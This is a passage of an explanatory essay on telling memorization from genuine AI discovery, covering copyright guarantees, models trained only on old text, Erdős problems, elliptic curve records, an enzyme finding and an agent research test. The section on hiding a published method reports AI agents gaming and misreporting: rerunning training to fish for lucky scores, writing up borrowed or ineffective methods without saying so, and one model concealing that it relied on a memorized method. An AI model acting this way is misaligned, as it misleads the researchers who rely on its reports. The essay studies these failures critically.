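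*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that models can meet this definition and still copy. One example relies on the scaling step. If the first model is certain to respond with the poem, the lower of the two models' probabilities is zero for every other output, so scaling makes the combined model certain to recite the poem too. The prompt needs to contain only the poem's ideas, not its wording. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, because k can differ for every prompt and is enormous for this one.

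Another example is a model that keeps k small for all prompts. Each answer can still reveal a little of the training data, so a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct all of it. Cohen designed both models to defeat the definition, but he accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in practice.

Cohen's alternative borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers write a compatible product from a description without seeing the original, much as Altai's eight programmers did. The comparison model trains on data that excludes the work and everything derived from it. Cohen calls a user careful if their chance of copying anything with the comparison model is at most β, and he calls a training method clean if it guarantees that every careful user's chance with the real model is at most κ. The guarantee covers whole conversations, including prompts based on the work's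 ideas. It doesn't protect users who would have copied anyway, such as someone who pastes the work into the prompt.

This is close to the comparison a tester needs to measure the exposure effect. It removes reworded copies of a test question along with the original but keeps independent texts about the same method. It also separates what the model remembers from what the tester reveals in the prompt.

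Cohen proved that a developer can achieve this protection with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single item can change the model's behavior. The limit is a number ε, and a lower value means less influence. In the simplest version, if the data gives access to N copyrighted works, the guarantee is

κ = (N · e^ε + 1) · β

With ε at 5 and 200,000 works, the user's risk grows by a factor of about 30 million. To keep it below 10%, the user's chance of copying in the clean room must be below about three in a billion. Cohen's own example uses one in a million, which doesn't follow from his formula. He guesses that a conscientious user could reduce the chance of copying to between one in a million and one in a billion.

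The proof also requires that at most one item in the training data derives from any given work. Cohen thinks this is possible for a fine-tuning set of tens of thousands of items but "hopeless" for pretraining. Well-known benchmark questions would violate the condition because they have been copied and reworded so often.

### Models trained only on old text

A cutoff date can remove a whole subject from the training data without a search for every document about it. No text from before 1931 explains the programming language Python, so a model trained only on such text can't have learned Python from it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe such a model, with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens of training text. They tested a series of these models on problems from HumanEval, with a few sample Python programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem.

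The models solved some problems, and larger ones did slightly better, though all were far behind similar models trained on web text. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood inverse functions. But with 100 attempts, a model that only made small changes to the example might also have found the decoder.

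Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text instead of old books, using the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard benchmarks, but its lead shrank by roughly half when questions that would have made no sense in 1930 were left out. Poor scans of the old books may explain some of the remaining lead. The comparison therefore can't show how much the twin gained from exposure to the tests.

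In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested their model, TypewriterLM, on modern school science questions from ARC. It scored 43.3% on the easy set, well above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The model can't have memorized questions written a century later, although old textbooks may have contained many of the facts. On the harder set it scored 27.9%, close to guessing. Luo and colleagues cite the similarity to GPT-2 XL's score as evidence of reasoning, but that score was only 28.2%, also close to guessing.

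They also found that style alone can change a score. They took everyday questions from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and had Claude rewrite them in the prose of around 1800. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Added difficulty alone can't explain these results, since the scores moved in opposite directions. A drop after rewording may therefore mean only that a model is less used to the new style.

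Some model families have a new training cutoff every year. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models trained on text from before 1918, describes ChronoGPT as a series with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. A tester could compare the versions from before and after a benchmark appeared, but the later one would also have been trained on other text published that year.

### Checking for later text

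All these results depend on keeping later text out of the training data. Filtering by date isn't enough, because old books can have modern introductions and catalogues can give the wrong date. Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction", yet they report that an earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's legislation of 1933 to 1935. The larger model can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. According to mhla's model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the training data for the standard version of GPT-1900, another historical model, includes some text from after 1900.

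Later training can also introduce modern knowledge. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) gives a formal condition for avoiding leaks, which must hold in both pretraining and instruction tuning. Talkie's chat version doesn't strictly meet it, because Claude judged its answers and took part in some of its training conversations. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues built the training answers from the words of old documents, although modern models helped write and select the questions.

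Luo and colleagues checked for leaks by asking several historical models about 1,744 events from before and after their cutoffs. One version of TypewriterLM correctly explained and dated 6.2% of the earlier events and 0.1% of the later ones, or about one event in 1,168. But the test is better at proving that a leak exists than at ruling one out, because a model that recalls so few of the events it should know would also fail to recall most of those that leaked. By the same standard, Talkie's chat version recalled 34.5% of earlier events and no later ones, even though its developers had already found leaks.

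When Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, they found a mistake in how they had dated journals and other series. The catalogue gave the year a series began, so later volumes had passed the filter.

The most careful check of this kind is Alex Liu's *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of classical Chinese whose training text was meant to stop at 1840. The books had no publication dates, so Liu initially dated each one by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When given a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, the model continued with the next one. After Liu re-dated the books and trained a new model, the first character of that name fell from first to 203rd among the model's predictions.

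Liu then compared the new model's surprise at historical accounts with a modern model's. Its relative surprise was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. To find out what this measured, he trained three smaller models with different cutoffs. One used the same books as the main model, and another used those books plus later court records and other late works. The additions amounted to only 2.7% of the original text but cut the rise from 33% to 16%. The results for these two models began to differ in the 1820s, where the added records start, so the measure depends on which sources a model was trained on. It can't establish an exact cutoff, and some models of older Chinese without an 1840 cutoff also showed a rise, though a smaller one.

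Finally, Liu searched the cleaned books for signs of later text that his filters had not checked for. He found 14 dates from the 1840s, at least four books that may be too recent, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor. His tests on the model had revealed none of this.

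## Discoveries checked against the earlier literature

Developers of historical models try to remove every text that could give away an answer, but they keep finding texts they missed. A truly unsolved problem has no such text, so a model that solves it can't have retrieved the solution. But the model may have retrieved the method, and a problem considered open may already have a solution that nobody noticed.

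Judging a claimed discovery requires knowing what the model produced, what already existed, what the model had access to, and how closely the result matches earlier work. The earlier work may contain the whole answer, as the exact or reworded copies of the baker question do, or only a method that the model applied to something new.

### Problems that were open only on a list

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom began cataloguing them on a website in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 1,217 problems on the site, of which 652 are unsolved.

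On October 12, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5-pro was "superhuman at literature search". He said it had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then reported solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, The Decoder reported.

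Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom calling Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers, and Weil deleted his post.

GPT-5 had therefore cited complete solutions that were already in print. This is retrieval at the most specific level, but it was still useful because Bloom had not found those papers. They may have been hard to find by keyword. Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to decide on the most sensible version of each, as Quanta Magazine describes, so an older paper might answer the same question in different terms. The episode supports a claim that GPT-5 was good at searching the literature, but not Weil's claim that it had solved open problems.

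In the months that followed, AI tools helped to move about 100 Erdős problems into the solved column, by a count that the mathematician Terence Tao started. Most of this help was again literature search. In many cases, though, models combined existing theorems into a solution. Each theorem was already in print, but the combination could be new. (Copyright law has a similar category, since an author can be original in arranging elements that nobody owns.)

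### How later proofs have been checked

OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when it announced a disproof that settled an 80-year-old problem. It published supporting remarks by mathematicians alongside the announcement, including Noga Alon, Melanie Wood and Bloom himself, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Experts can check every step of a disproof, so their approval is strong evidence that it is correct. It is somewhat weaker evidence that the result is new, since Bloom knew the Erdős problems better than almost anyone and had still missed ten published solutions.

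The more famous a problem is, the less likely it is that an earlier solution was overlooked. According to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, so anyone who had solved it earlier would have had good reason to make the solution known. The model is therefore very unlikely to have copied its answer from a forgotten paper, and a solution to such a famous problem is good evidence of generalization.

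A correct proof doesn't show where its ideas came from. To find out, somebody has to compare its steps with earlier papers and examine the record of the work, including the prompts, any suggestions from people and the failed attempts.

Mathematicians made part of that comparison in a test called First Proof. Ten researchers from different fields each contributed a problem they had solved in their own work but not yet published. Four AI systems attempted the problems, and anonymous specialists graded the answers. The results came out on June 10, 2026. A team from ETH Zurich did best, with a system in which three chatbots reviewed and improved ChatGPT's answers. It solved six of the ten problems according to 王 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a news report in Chinese, and six or seven according to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

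None of the solutions was public, so the systems can't have recalled them. But many answers drew heavily on published work. Several used methods from earlier papers on similar problems, and some passages repeated those papers sentence by sentence, without citing them. This surprised Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team. In a copyright case, those passages would be evidence of copying. They matter less to a claim that a model can do research-level mathematics, because mathematicians also build on published methods, though they are expected to cite them.

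No team solved the other four problems. On some, the systems never found the key idea that the human solver had used, and on others they found the right approach but couldn't complete the details. Williams suspected that these problems were further from the published literature, both in their subject and in the ideas in their proofs, but not necessarily harder. If she is right, the systems could extend known methods but had trouble when a problem needed something less familiar. Ten problems are too few to establish this, and developers have released stronger models since June. Rerunning the same problems wouldn't settle it either, because they are now public.

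### New curves from an old method

The record for elliptic curves is easier to analyze because mathematicians know which method produced it. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form

y² = x³ + ax + b

where a and b are fixed numbers. (A few combinations of a and b don't count.) Mathematicians look for rational points, where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. For example, the curve y² = x³ − 2 contains the point (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), which is another rational point. Repeating steps like this one produces infinitely many. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to reach all of its rational points in this way, apart from at most finitely many. This curve has rank 1.

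High ranks are extremely rare. Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell of Anthropic announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31, found with Claude. The current record is 32, and *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI, reports that people have found three curves of that rank.

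These curves are new, and anyone can check them. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's public entry for the rank-31 curve, *curve #302*, lists 31 independent points. *Rank ≥ 32*, a page kept by the mathematician Andrej Dujella, lists 32 for one of the record curves. No one had published a curve of such high rank before, so Claude is very unlikely to have recalled one from its training data.

The method, however, is 20 years old. Elkies discovered that slices of a particular surface can yield high-rank curves, and all the new curves came from that technique. It is well known among number theorists, so a large model has almost certainly trained on descriptions of it. Alpöge and Howell also know the field well, although Bischoff reports that their prompt was relatively simple. The overlap with earlier work is therefore in the method, as with Altai's rewritten program. Dujella calls AI "a real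 participant in the search" but notes that a human constructed the surface that makes the records possible.

That surface was the only useful one known for many years. Since August, Samuel Li, a microchip engineer and amateur number theorist, has found several others that work about as well. Finding new surfaces is a bigger step than finding another curve on the old one, but Quanta Magazine credits it to Li and doesn't describe what part AI played.

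Li estimates that he and others have examined about 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank 32. Lewis Combes, who helped to find one of them, had half expected a new record every week after August, which would have suggested that someone had a secret method for reaching any rank. But the records stopped at 32, and he sees no sign that anyone has such a method.

### An enzyme system that two teams found

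On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. A long row of repeated DNA sequences, each about 200 letters long, lies next to the gene for the enzyme. CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, first attracted attention because of similar repeats. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

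In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a search through 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents took part. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20 for further study. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction".

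Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this account. His team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared its unpublished work with Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes him calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times.

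The two findings match at a very specific level, and someone had given the Copenhagen work to Claude. In a copyright case, access and similarity together would support an inference of copying. But Claude processed the work in conversations with the Copenhagen team, and if Anthropic's reply is accurate, nothing from those conversations reached the weights of the model that ran the search, so that model had no exposure to the work.

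The similarity is also weaker evidence than it looks. The enzyme system exists in nature, so anyone who surveys the right viruses carefully enough may find it, just as two directories of the same town will list the same telephone numbers. Shared arbitrary details would be much stronger evidence, such as the same unusual boundary around the enzyme family or the same mistake in describing it. Nobody appears to have reported such a detail.

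Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude made the observation itself. Transcripts show it examining the DNA directly and recognizing that the repeats were unusual, and the researchers traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence about how Claude noticed the repeats once it was looking at the right stretch of DNA, but weaker evidence about why the agents were looking there. People made at least one important decision, since Yoon and colleagues write that they chose reverse transcriptases as their test case. Choosing a promising enzyme family can greatly improve the odds of a discovery, even without pointing to any particular gene.

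Outsiders could judge the dispute better if Anthropic released the full prompts and transcripts and let an independent party check its training records. Repeating the search with a model that finished training before the Copenhagen team first used Claude would also help. Checking the literature wouldn't help, because the earlier work was unpublished. A model's developers can honestly believe a result is new when another team already has it but hasn't published it.

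### Hiding a published method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI chose the target in advance, so it didn't have to find out afterwards what already existed. Agents had to invent a way to improve a model's post-training, and the researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that attempts a programming task learns only whether each attempt passed or failed. But the software often also produces an error message that explains what went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, reports that the method turns that message into much more detailed guidance, with the model acting as its own teacher.

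GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had finished training before they could learn about SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors and no internet access. Two newer models, which showed signs of having memorized the paper, also attempted the task:

| Model | Knew of SDPO? | What it submitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | A method apparently copied from earlier ones | 15% of SDPO's gain, after allowing for slower training |
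| Claude Fable 5 | No | A new technique | No real gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | A method based on a partial version of SDPO | The highest score, but below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | Another method, after it tried SDPO and gave up | Below SDPO's |

Astra didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, but it searched the code it had been given for "SDPO". A model that had worked out the idea independently would have had no reason to look for that name, which is the kind of arbitrary detail that reveals copying. Owen and Bye attribute most of Astra's score to memorization.

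Astra is also a more capable model than Sol, so the difference between them doesn't cleanly measure how much knowing the paper helped. A fairer test compares the same model with and without the paper. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the full text, and it still didn't match the published result. A model can therefore recall a method and still fail to make it work, which complicates using such tests to detect retrieval.

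The agents' write-ups were unreliable evidence of novelty. Sol and Fable 5 described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or came from earlier work. They also repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye had to read the agents' reasoning and discount these chance gains before they could assess the results.

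The comparison covers only one task with one target, and it is hard on the agents. SDPO is a published success, whereas many ideas that researchers try fail and never become papers, so a typical human team with the same budget might also have fallen short. However, Prime Intellect, an AI company, reached a similar result in its own experiments. It gave agents no internet access and found that none produced a fundamentally new method. The ideas that worked all resembled ones in the literature.

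### One success and a success rate

A single verified proof shows that a model can solve at least one problem whose answer it couldn't have retrieved, no matter how many attempts failed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one proof, and that proof is as valid as one found on the first attempt.

A benchmark score, by contrast, estimates how often a model succeeds. On a test that allows one attempt per question, the same model would score about 1% on problems like that one. Suppose one company tries 1,000 open problems and another tries ten, and each solves four. Their announcements could look identical, although the first company's success rate is 0.4% and the second's is 40%.

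A fixed list of problems makes the failures visible, so Epoch AI has turned the Erdős problems into a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős. Its users will still have to check each solution against the literature, or a model could get credit for finding an old paper. Results would also apply mainly to the kinds of mathematics on the list. Bloom told Physics World that AI did much better in some fields than in others and that, as far as he knew, it had done nothing interesting in category theory, a highly abstract branch of mathematics. That may have changed as models have improved, but success in one field is still weak evidence about performance in another.

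Discoveries are also often made under different conditions from benchmark tests. Alpöge and Howell used a version of Claude that isn't available to the public, and they knew the subject well enough to choose a promising problem and recognize a good result. A benchmark score for a public model measures how well it works alone on questions someone else chose.

A model that can prove a new theorem can probably do a lot of contest mathematics without remembering the answers, so it would be a mistake to attribute its whole AIME score to contamination. But the same model may also have trained on the AIME questions, and its proof doesn't show how many points that added. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested could plainly do mathematics, yet on average they did worse on new versions of the 2024 exam. To find out whether a model's score on a particular exam is too high, a tester has to check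 for contamination on that exam.
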